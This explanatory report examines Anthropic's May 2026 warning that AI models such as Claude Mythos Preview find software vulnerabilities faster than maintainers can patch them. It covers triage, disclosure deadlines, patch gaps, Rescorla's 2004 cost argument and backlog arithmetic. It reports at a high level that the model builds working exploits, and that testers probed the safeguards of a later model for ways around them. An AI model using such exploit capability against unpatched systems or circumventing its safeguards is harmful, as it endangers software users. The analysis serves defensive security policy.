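# Anthropic's May 2026 warning that AI finds software flaws faster than they can be patched

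## How a software flaw gets from discovery to an installed patch

On 22 May 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that artificial intelligence had begun to find software flaws faster than people could repair them. The warning appeared in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first progress report on a programme in which about 50 partners had used an unreleased AI model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic wrote that finding flaws used to be the slow part of software security, but that the slow part is now checking the findings, telling the people responsible and writing the repairs. It expects such models to make software far safer in the long run, but says the "interim period" of fast discovery and slow repair brings new risks. The warning matters to people who only use software because they cannot repair it themselves. The owner of a phone or a home router depends on others to find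 a flaw before criminals do, fix it and send out an update, and remains exposed until the update is installed.

The model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes as a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not train specially for security work. Given a short instruction and access to a program, it reads the code, guesses where the program might fail, tests those guesses, and returns a report with a working exploit (a method or program that uses the flaw). On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing to give selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model for defensive work only. It extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in June. In October it merged Glasswing into a wider scheme for vetted security professionals, as CNA reported in *Anthropic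 opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

### Finding a flaw and checking it

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use to do harm. In the spring of 2026, Claude found one in wolfSSL, an open-source library (code that other programs include) for encrypted connections. Billions of devices use it. wolfSSL checks the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, but part of that check was missing, so an attacker could have forged a certificate and set up a fake banking site that looked genuine. The dates in Anthropic's public record of the case, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, show that Claude had found the mistake by 26 March.

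A search first produces only a candidate, which is either a crash or a hypothesis that something could go wrong. Somebody then has to triage it, which means reproducing the problem, deciding whether it is real, checking whether anyone has already reported it, and judging how much it matters. For part of its open-source work, Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms, which reproduce each finding, grade it and write the report that goes to the project. Anthropic sends other findings straight to the projects without that independent check, in some cases because the maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project and decide on its fixes) asked for them in that form, as its disclosure dashboard explains (Anthropic, 2026). In earlier work on the Firefox browser, Claude produced candidates faster than people could check them. While Anthropic's researchers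 were validating and submitting a single bug, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Somebody had to look at each of the fifty, because a crash is not necessarily a vulnerability.

Anthropic's own staff triaged the wolfSSL certificate flaw and wrote to the project the same day. An outside firm, Calif, handled a different wolfSSL flaw, which allowed someone to tamper with certain encrypted messages, and judged it a "true positive". Anthropic's *ANT-2026-P23DVQM2 · wolfssl/wolfssl* gives 29 March as the date of discovery and 5 April as the date Calif reported it.

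A true positive is a finding that a checker has confirmed as a real flaw, and the true-positive rate is the share of checked findings that pass. As Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines it, the rate includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Maintainers may also agree that a finding is a mistake in the code but not that it is a vulnerability. In November 2026 an automated Anthropic service reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The project's maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post by curl's lead developer. The remaining report was wrong, and the change it recommended would have introduced the weakness it described. The service had graded 44 of the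 45 as low severity, and curl had recently raised its bar for that grade, so the result is little evidence about more serious findings.

Severity is a grade for how much damage a flaw allows, usually low, medium, high or critical. Many people derive it from a scoring system called CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, gives the certificate flaw a score of 9.3, which is critical. Scores can differ widely between versions of CVSS. The message-tampering flaw gets 5.9 under version 3.1 and 8.7 under version 4.0. A high grade also does not mean that a working attack exists. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Firefox's engineers grade a bug as high from the kind of crash it causes, generally without building an exploit. In most cases one such bug would not be enough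 to take over the browser, because an attacker would still have to get past other layers of protection.

### Writing the patch and getting it installed

After triage, the finder privately reports the flaw to the vendor, who makes the product. The guide by CERT/CC, a long-standing coordination centre for software flaws, distinguishes these two roles from the deployer, who has to install the fix. A coordinator sometimes joins them, for instance when the vendor does not answer. The vendor must then understand the flaw, write a patch (a change to the software that removes the vulnerability), test that it works and breaks nothing else, and release it.

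How hard this is depends a good deal on whose code it is. When Mozilla used Mythos Preview on Firefox, it was searching its own code. It built its own system for running the model, the engineers who received the bugs helped tune that system, and Mozilla already had the staff and release schedule to deal with the results. Even so, more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, while others triaged bugs, tested fixes and managed releases, and Mozilla wrote of "long days over the last few months".

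A small open-source project has to do the same kind of work with far fewer people and no control over how much arrives. The curl maintainers spread their 45 reports over several days to make the work more manageable. Many reports came with a suggested patch, and a few of these were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read a very long report and then write the fix. When the lead developer published his account, eleven of the problems were still unresolved. Anthropic similarly said in May that companies were patching their own code faster than open-source projects were because those projects usually depend on volunteers, who also have to work through coordinated disclosure. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

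wolfSSL was quick. It acknowledged the certificate flaw on the day of the report and released the patch on 8 April, 13 days later. A company of the same name maintains the library, so this is probably a poor guide to what volunteers can manage.

The flaw also received a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. According to MITRE's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026), wolfSSL reserved CVE-2026-5194 on 30 March and published the entry on 9 April. The patch was one of many in version 5.9.1 of the library. The release notes, forwarded to a security mailing list in Solar Designer's *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes* (2026), cover 21 CVEs: one critical, nine high, six medium and five low.

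A released patch protects only those who have installed it. Patches to a library such as wolfSSL take longer to reach users, because a router's owner cannot install the new version until the router's maker builds it into an update and sends that out. Willis (2025), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap", to distinguish it from the ordinary patch gap between a vendor's release and the user's installation. Project Zero considers a flaw fixed for the end user only "when they download the update and install it" (quoted in iTnews, *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*). Public records mostly do not show whether users have done so. Anthropic's dashboard has a column for flaws "patched upstream", with a caution that this does not guarantee wide installation, and Mosk gives the same caution about his data on vendors' fixes.

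### Disclosure deadlines, and why public counts run late

The finder and the vendor normally keep a flaw secret while the vendor works on a fix, and the finder publishes it after an agreed time. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, was once known as "responsible disclosure". OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* prefers the newer name because at least two parties, each with their own interests, have to work together. The deadline protects users, because without one a vendor could leave a secret flaw unrepaired indefinitely.

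Anthropic said in the May report that it publishes flaws 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, pointed out that one passage of the underlying policy promised to share details after 90 days or on release of a patch, whichever came first, while another promised to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two are compatible if the first passage refers only to announcing the flaw, but maintainers should not have to guess that. Finders also count the 90 days from different dates. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, as it stood in June 2026, the 90 days ran from the report to the vendor, and details followed 30 days after a timely patch. A flaw patched on day 47 would therefore become public on day 77, compared with about day 92 under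 Anthropic's 45-day wait.

Anthropic may grant 14 more days to a vendor who is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic instead aims for a patch or other protection within seven days. It also tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it will shorten its 90-day deadline for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the new deadlines at 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, with a 30-day wait after a patch before publishing the full details. Earlier reports keep the 90-day deadline.

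Because of this secrecy, public counts of flaws lag behind discovery. Anthropic knew of the wolfSSL certificate flaw on 26 March, but a count of published CVEs on 7 April would have missed it. Anthropic's May report named the flaw, which had been patched by then, but Anthropic withheld its analysis until 2 June, 68 days after the discovery. Its public ledger also releases details in stages. Until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, an entry shows only a date and a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding, which lets outsiders verify later that nobody has altered the details. The entry shows status and severity once the report has gone out, and the project's name only when the disclosure window closes. In June, Garrity found 27 fixed flaws in the ledger, compared with 1,596 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Mozilla, too, ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several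 months after the fix.

The ledger's patch dates can be later than the release dates. It lists 7 May for the patch to the message-tampering flaw, but the release containing that patch came out on 8 April. CVE counts can also differ from flaw counts. Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers, while Anthropic's dashboard links one finding in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, to two.

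### The danger before a patch and the danger after it

Until a patch exists, an attacker may find the same flaw independently. A flaw that attackers use before there is a patch is called a zero-day, and users can do little about it except limit the damage. Mosk cites research by Jibunoh and colleagues in which such flaws stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, after someone had detected the attack.

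The 90-day convention rests on the assumption that two parties seldom find the same flaw within a few months. Anthropic no longer believes this. When it explained its new deadlines, it wrote that it was seeing more rediscovery and that a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another" (quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*). It gave no rate there, but individual cases are easy to find. Anthropic's dashboard lists CVE-2026-5448, a low-severity flaw fixed in wolfSSL 5.9.1, as Anthropic's own finding, but wolfSSL thanks two researchers at a Korean university in its release notes. Garrity mentions an OpenSSL flaw that Anthropic reported well after the security firm AISLE had supplied a fix. These finders were all well-meaning, but a criminal could also find a flaw that someone else has already discovered. On the day of Anthropic's warning, a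 contributor to the open-source security list hosted by Openwall (2026) worried that people now use commercial chatbots to work on secret flaws, and that if the operators train on those conversations, the next user may find the same flaw more easily. The contributor gave no evidence that this had happened.

Releasing the patch ends this danger for those who install it but creates another for everyone else. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see which lines changed, and work out the mistake. This takes hardly any effort with open-source software. wolfSSL's notes of 8 April described the missing checks in a sentence and gave the number of the code change that restored them. By holding back its full report until June, Anthropic withheld ready-made instructions, which gave some protection, but the location of the flaw was public from the first day. AI also makes the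 remaining work easier. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* lists closing the patch gap as its first recommendation, on the grounds that models are very good at recognising known flaws in systems that lack the available patch. Mosk cites research from 2012 in which attacks on a vulnerability could increase by several orders of magnitude once it became public.

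A disclosure policy has to balance these two dangers. A long period of secrecy gives the vendor time to write a sound patch, but also gives attackers time to find the flaw on their own. Publishing details soon after a patch helps defenders recognise attacks, but also helps attackers target anyone slow to update. Google and Anthropic have both decided that faster disclosure is now the better choice. Google's Project Zero publishes 90 days after its report whether or not a patch exists, and will cut that to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Unlike Anthropic, it applies the same deadline to flaws of every severity, arguing that severity has no bearing on how likely attackers are to find them. Shorter deadlines get patches to users sooner only if maintainers have time to write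 them, and the security researcher Marcus Hutchins objected, in ITPro's account, that Project Zero's deadlines would fall on maintainers who are already under strain and would eventually "burn out and give up".

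## Before the report: doubts about bug-finding and the first warnings of spring 2026

Security researchers have not always agreed that anyone should look for software flaws, though people who argue about disclosure deadlines take this for granted. Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) set out the case against looking, and its reasoning is still useful because it separates the quantities that determine whether finding a flaw helps or harms the software's users.

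### Rescorla's argument

Rescorla compared two ways a flaw can come to light. If a well-meaning researcher finds it, the vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw at the same time, and they attack users who have not yet installed the patch. If an attacker finds it, secret attacks come first. Once somebody notices them, the vendor publishes a patch, and the same public attacks follow. A researcher who finds the flaw first therefore spares users the secret attacks but not the public ones. If nobody else would ever have found the flaw, the researcher has caused the public attacks.

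Let A be the cost of the attacks that follow publication, S the cost of the secret attacks before it, and p the chance that an attacker would eventually find the flaw if the researcher kept quiet. Publishing costs A for certain. Silence costs nothing if the flaw stays unknown, and S + A if an attacker finds it. Publishing lowers the expected cost only if

p × (S + A) > A

Most of the argument is about p. Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, so the chance that someone finds a given flaw during a program's life is the number of flaws found divided by the number the program contains. The chance of a second discovery cannot be higher than that.

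Suppose that people find 100 flaws in each of two programs over its lifetime, and that the first program contains 125 flaws and the second 10,000. Suppose also that, for any one flaw, the public attacks cost $1 million and the secret attacks would add $500,000. In the first program, p can be as high as 80%, so silence has an expected cost of up to $1.2 million and publishing can be the better choice. In the second, p is at most 1%, so silence costs no more than $15,000, while publishing still costs $1 million. Secret attacks would have to be more than 99 times as costly as public ones for publishing to be the better choice there. Fixing 100 flaws also does little for the quality of the second program, because 9,900 remain, compared with 25 in the first.

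Rescorla used a public vulnerability database, as of May 2003, to find out which program real software resembles. If searching uses up the supply of flaws, discoveries should become rarer as a program ages. The paper found no statistically reliable slowdown in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software. For the years 1997 to 2000, discoveries clearly declined only among flaws introduced in 1999. On the interpretation most favourable to bug-finding, flaws had a half-life of about 2.5 years, though a later passage of the paper says 3.5.

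Even if every flaw comes out eventually, silence postpones the damage, and economists usually give later losses less weight. Rescorla calculated that at a discount rate of 3% a year, publishing would break even only if discovery by an attacker did 12% more damage than discovery by a researcher. At a rate of 12%, it would have to do 52% more. Rescorla doubted that the difference was so large, because administrators tend to notice secret attacks fairly soon.

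Rescorla advised putting somewhat less effort into finding flaws and more into recovering from attacks and installing patches faster. Automatic updates would reduce A, making it more worthwhile to find flaws, while attackers who learn to build exploits quickly from published patches increase A. He also limited his claim in ways that matter for 2026. It covered the routine publication of more examples of known kinds of mistake, and it left open whether research into automatic discovery might be worthwhile. Finding a flaw might also be worthwhile for a vendor who could fix it without revealing it, though open-source projects generally cannot do this.

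### The replies

In a mailing-list thread named after the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon (2004) rejected the idea that discoveries are random. Simon argued from long experience that when one person finds a bug, others are likely to find it too. Rescorla conceded that how often this happens was an open question that needed more study.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, measured how often people independently found the same flaw. Ozment searched Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for flaws that two or more people had reported before Microsoft finished the patch, then used the finders' reports and emails to confirm that they had worked independently. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited anybody, 14 (7.7%) met this test. That is probably an undercount, because Microsoft may not have credited every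 later report and seldom took more than seven months to patch a flaw, which limited the time for someone else to find it.

Rescorla's strongest conclusion depended on p being close to zero, and Ozment showed that it was not. But a p of 7.7% alone does not reverse the conclusion, because secret attacks would still have to do more than 12 times as much damage as public ones. Ozment measured a window of months, though, while p covers the whole life of a program, and an attacker who found one of these flaws would not have reported it to Microsoft. The true value must have been higher, by an unknown amount.

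Ozment's reasons for expecting rediscovery still hold. People use similar tools, concentrate on the small part of a program that matters most for security, and all look for a new type of mistake once it becomes known. Two teams running similar AI models over the same code are an extreme case, so duplicate findings like those in wolfSSL and OpenSSL are unsurprising.

Ozment also re-examined whether searching for flaws depletes the supply, using cleaner data on the operating system OpenBSD. Two statistical models fitted the data. One implied that about 4 flaws remained in version 2.2, and the other about 11. Ozment warned that a model without any depletion might fit too. A larger 2006 study with Stuart Schechter also found a decline, but it started later and was slower than in the earlier analysis.

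Other replies concerned the secret attacks, which Rescorla had assumed to be fairly small because few attackers would know of the flaw. Birger Tödtmann (2004) objected in the same thread that an attacker could use an unknown flaw for an automated attack on the scale of Code Red or Slammer, two programs that had spread by themselves across the internet. Arnold Reinhold, in a message that Rescorla quoted, thought that organised criminals and hostile governments were probably collecting flaws for later use. If so, S is larger than Rescorla supposed, and attackers already have some of the flaws that researchers find. Rescorla accepts in his paper that publishing a flaw brings an immediate benefit when attackers already have it, but argues that this must be rare if second discoveries are rare. Reinhold's objection therefore also depends largely on p.

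Rescorla also quoted Ariel Waissbein, who saw the benefit as the security community learning from its mistakes and finding conclusive solutions, a benefit the inequality does not include.

### Incentives and scarce experts

Rescorla's inequality adds up costs without distinguishing who bears them. Ross Anderson had raised that issue in 2001, arguing that insecurity comes at least as much from perverse incentives as from technical failings. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) applies the point to a vendor who knowingly releases a product with flaws. The vendor saves time and money while the user bears the risk, and the price does not reflect the flaws because the buyer cannot see them. Discovering more flaws does not change these incentives and may only give the vendor more repairs to put off.

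Sistany also summarises a recent essay by Adam Chlipala about why attackers had left most software alone. Chlipala argues that a shortage of experts, rather than any technical defence, had protected it. The few people who could find serious flaws spent their time on the few programs where a flaw would fetch a good price, and other software was not worth their trouble. Automated discovery removes that protection. Chlipala sees a remedy in the fact that it also makes finding flaws cheaper for developers, who can now scan their code before releasing it. Chlipala also recommends formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program cannot contain a given kind of mistake. Sistany mostly agrees but thinks Chlipala underrates the problem of old software, which often has neither a modern release process that could include scanning nor a precise specification to verify it against.

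In Rescorla's terms, easier discovery raises p. Suppose that AI allows people to find 8,000 of the large program's 10,000 flaws instead of 100. The ceiling on p rises from 1% to 80%, and the calculation can now favour publishing instead of silence. But A rises too, because the same tools speed up attacks on users who have not yet installed a patch. Rescorla's model also assumes that the patch comes out when the flaw is published, so it doesn't account for a backlog of flaws that researchers have found but nobody has fixed. Such a backlog began to grow in the spring of 2026.

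### April 2026

Anthropic's models were finding flaws in bulk before Mythos Preview. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* credits the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 with 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities. It describes a very simple method in which a short script sends the model the same request for every file in a program, and the reports then go back through the model one at a time.

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, it said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the details the same day in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They reported that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, the worst of them a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash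 machines remotely. Ozment had seen the stock of flaws in OpenBSD shrinking, but two more decades of searching had evidently not eliminated them.

The post also supports Chlipala's point about expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit by the next morning. In an experiment on flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

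Over 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, but at that date the figure reflected Anthropic's own queue more than slow maintainers. The search had been running for only a few weeks. Anthropic triaged every finding and sent the most severe ones to outside professionals, who validated them before any maintainer was told. Carlini and colleagues attribute the small number of patches to the length of this process. They also calculated the share from "potential vulnerabilities", most of which no outsider had yet examined.

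The professionals had reviewed 198 reports by then. Their severity grades matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one grade in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining findings were as accurate, Anthropic would have more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. They added that the company might eventually have to relax its human-review requirement.

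Carlini and colleagues expected the danger to be temporary. When fuzzers (tools that feed a program masses of random input until it crashes) first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers. They did, but they are now a standard part of defence. The researchers predicted that language models would follow the same course, with defenders gaining the advantage in the long run, though attackers might have it in the short run if AI companies released such models carelessly. They added that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because a fuzzer only produces crashes, while Mythos Preview also writes exploits.

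Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and presented Glasswing as a head start for defenders. It offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Participants could use the credits to repair flaws as well as find them, but not to pay volunteers for their time. Anthropic knew from the start that finding flaws would be only part of the work, and it planned recommendations on subjects including disclosure, triage and automated patching. It also promised a public report within 90 days.

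Later that month, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, warned in its "AI Vulnerability Storm" paper that the volume of flaws would overwhelm security teams, and an article on the website Security Boulevard objected that defenders could not even fix the flaws they already knew about. This is close to Rescorla's old advice that if known flaws are already waiting for repair, the next hour of work may do more good in patching than in searching.

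Defenders could only guess how much time they had. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would catch up in about six months. But the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and intelligence agency, said in April that it was no longer safe to assume hostile actors would lag the best models by many months, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The agency noted that researchers had already reproduced many of Mythos Preview's discoveries with cheap open-weight models.

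That last point is weaker than it looks, because reproducing a published discovery is much easier than making it. Carlini and colleagues had turned to unknown flaws because a model tested on known ones may just remember the answer. The results do suggest that attackers could use the cheap models against people who have not patched published flaws.

### The "patch wave"

On 1 May, according to SQ Magazine's *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning by its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, about technical debt, the postponed repairs and outdated code that build up when companies put short-term gains ahead of sound products. Whitehouse warned that skilled people with AI could now exploit this debt "at scale and at pace", and he expected a "forced correction" across all types of software. He said organisations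 should prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates in response to newly disclosed flaws.

Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* gives the fullest account of Whitehouse's advice, which was mostly about the order and speed of patching. Whitehouse advised organisations to identify the systems attackers can reach from the internet and start there, then move on to their cloud services and finally their on-premises machines. If they cannot update everything, they should put internet-facing systems first and critical security systems next. They should switch on automatic updates, preferably ones that need no restart, and where that is impossible they should accept that frequent patching will sometimes disrupt their work. For deciding what to patch first, the NCSC suggested a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorisation, with faster treatment for any flaw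 that attackers are already using.

Some of the debt is in products that no longer receive patches. Organisations have to replace these or bring them back under support, and The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports the NCSC's warning that some old technology may no longer be viable. The agency also asked larger organisations to check that their suppliers, including open-source ones, were ready. It told software makers to reduce the debt at its source with memory-safe programming, which rules out a common class of mistakes, and with containment, which limits what an attacker can do after breaking in.

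The security researcher Niels Provos (2026) went further in *The Day After the Zero-Days*, which was online by 20 May. He argued that faster patching cannot keep up with AI-driven discovery, and that developers should build software so that whole classes of bug become irrelevant. This would avoid the patching queue, but only for software that somebody is prepared to redesign.

Whitehouse and Anthropic were worried about different parts of the process. A wave of patches can arrive only if vendors write them quickly, and the difficulty is then installing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* attributes the expected surge to vendors using the new tools on their own products. Anthropic's report three weeks later described flaws for which no patch yet existed. Both problems can exist together, since companies such as Mozilla were patching their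 own code much faster than volunteers could. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of the work of installing patches, because a single update can fix hundreds, as Firefox 150 did.

Much of what Anthropic wrote on 22 May had been said before. In April, its own researchers had forecast a rough transition and an eventual advantage for defenders. The Cloud Security Alliance and Security Boulevard had described defenders with more flaws than they could handle, and the NCSC had called for faster patching, as Rescorla had in 2004. Anthropic's newer claim was that checking and reporting flaws had also become slow steps. Of these earlier writers, Carlini and colleagues came closest to making this claim when they explained why so few of their findings had led to a patch.

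## The argument of the report of 22 May 2026

Anthropic wrote its May report as a progress update and did not set out the warning as a formal argument. Put in order, its claims are roughly these:

1. Finding serious flaws has become cheap and easy.
2. Verifying the findings, reporting them and writing patches still takes human work, and the people who can do it are already overstretched.
3. Long delays already separate the discovery of a flaw, the release of a patch and its installation, and attackers can use that time.
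4. Models like Mythos Preview also make it much quicker and cheaper to build exploits.
5. Models with similar skills will soon be widely available.
6. No company has safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such models.

Anthropic concludes that the "interim period—while vulnerabilities are being rapidly discovered and slowly patched—presents new risks". It expects software to end up far safer, because developers will use the same AI models to catch mistakes before releasing their code.

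Some press coverage put this more strongly. The Decoder wrote of a "dangerous transition period" in its summary and a "high-risk transition period" in a heading, but Anthropic used neither phrase. Anthropic claimed less than the headlines did, since a risk can be new without increasing the total danger. But the gloomier tone had a basis in the rough transition that Carlini and colleagues had forecast in April. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) used the heading "Patching becomes the bottleneck" and described maintainers as a major bottleneck. Anthropic more broadly blamed "the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches", and much of the triage and reporting was its own job.

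### Which premises Anthropic supported with data

Anthropic gave the most evidence for the claim that flaws have become easy to find. Its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. But a higher count does not by itself mean a lower cost, and Anthropic gave no figure in May for the cost of finding a flaw. The April post has more information on cost. Besides the search of OpenBSD, Carlini and colleagues describe several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a heavily tested video-processing program, which cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws.

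Part of the surge may have come from spending. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the number of high and critical flaws from 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing's credits had paid for far more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which other AI scanners had already searched, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The cause of the surge hardly matters to the argument about repair, because checkers and maintainers have the same reports to handle either way. It matters more for predicting how long the surge will last, since a surge that depends on a large budget could shrink if the budget does.

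Far fewer flaws were patched than found, which is evidence that human work is now the limit. Several maintainers also told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity. But Anthropic acknowledged that the gap could have other causes.

Anthropic gave no figures for the existing delays in getting patches to users. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) published some on 8 June in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. The 18 Firefox patches they studied were readable in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before users could install the release containing them. On Windows, Microsoft's automatic patching service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Both are fast compared with most of the industry, so the premise that patches already reached users slowly looks sound.

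The claim about exploits has better support. Anthropic cited two new academic benchmarks and published the details the same day. In one, ExploitBench, a model receives a vulnerable version of the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch, and has to build an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine for 21 of 41 flaws. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one did twice with its developer's own tools. In the other benchmark, ExploitGym, with some standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview completed 157 of 898 tasks by using the intended flaw within two hours, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to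 13 months.

These benchmarks start from a known flaw, and a real attack involves much more than an exploit. Anthropic also pointed out that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated network attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute cautions that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, so it cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

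In the report, Anthropic forecast that models similar to Mythos Preview would soon be widely available, but it gave little evidence for this. Cheng and colleagues expected them within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on sale, was only partly comparable, although The Decoder thought it was such a model. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyber tasks as an early version of Mythos Preview, but the version that Glasswing partners received in April was much better at building exploits. Anthropic wrote that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, so attackers could expect help with discovery before they got equally good help with exploitation.

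Anthropic had direct knowledge of its own safeguards but offered no evidence about anyone else's. Its position also changed quickly. On 9 June, 18 days after the report, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards it called "robust enough for a general release". The public version cannot carry out cybersecurity tasks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and passes such requests to a weaker model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way around the safeguards, although the AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial.

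This weakens the premise as Anthropic stated it, but the argument requires only that one company release a comparable model without adequate safeguards.

### The May figures

By 22 May Mythos Preview had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but confirmed only 62.4% (1,094) as high or critical. Anthropic applied that share to the whole set:

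6,202 × 62.4% ≈ 3,870

The report said the model was on track to have found "nearly 3,900" serious flaws in open-source code. About 2,780 of these are an estimate, extrapolated from the checked findings to the 4,450 that nobody had yet checked.

The extrapolation is sound only if the checked findings are typical. They may not be, because in April Anthropic was sending the most severe findings to the professionals first. The model's severity grades also seem to have been less accurate by May. In April the professionals agreed with them exactly in 89% of cases, but by May the checkers had downgraded nearly a third of the real flaws that the model had called high or critical, though the two samples may contain different mixes of grades. If, hypothetically, only 40% of the unchecked findings were confirmed, the total would be about 2,900, still far more than maintainers had patched.

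Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed a further 827 but not yet reported them. The backlog of known, serious and unrepaired flaws was therefore:

530 − 75 = 455 reported but not patched

455 + 827 = 1,282 in total

Nearly two-thirds of these flaws had not been reported to anyone who could fix them, so it is misleading to call maintainers *the* bottleneck. Maintainers' limited capacity may still explain some of the delay, because Anthropic tries to send them no more reports than they can handle. On its dashboard, Anthropic attributed the unreported flaws to "capacity limitations" without saying whose.

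The total of 1,282 is approximate. Anthropic sent 175 of the 530 reported flaws directly to maintainers with only the model's severity rating. If the model's ratings were as accurate for these as for the checked findings, about 66 of them were less serious than rated.

The Decoder made the shortage of patches look worse by comparing 97 patches, for flaws of any severity, with 23,019 findings, most of which were unchecked candidates. Anthropic had reported only 1,596 findings to maintainers. Maintainers had patched 6% of those, and 14% of the serious ones, rather than the 0.4% that The Decoder's comparison implies.

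### How a backlog grows

The arithmetic of a backlog is simple. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, treat flaws as customers in a queue:

next week's backlog = this week's backlog + new flaws − flaws fixed

Anthropic published no weekly rates, so the rates in this table are invented. Each row starts from the 1,282 flaws of 22 May, and "new" means newly confirmed as serious.

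| Invented weekly rates | Weekly change | Backlog after 10 weeks | Backlog after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 new, 40 fixed | +60 | 1,882 | 2,842 |
| 100 new, 100 fixed | 0 | 1,282 | 1,282 |
| 100 new, 120 fixed | −20 | 1,082 | 762 |

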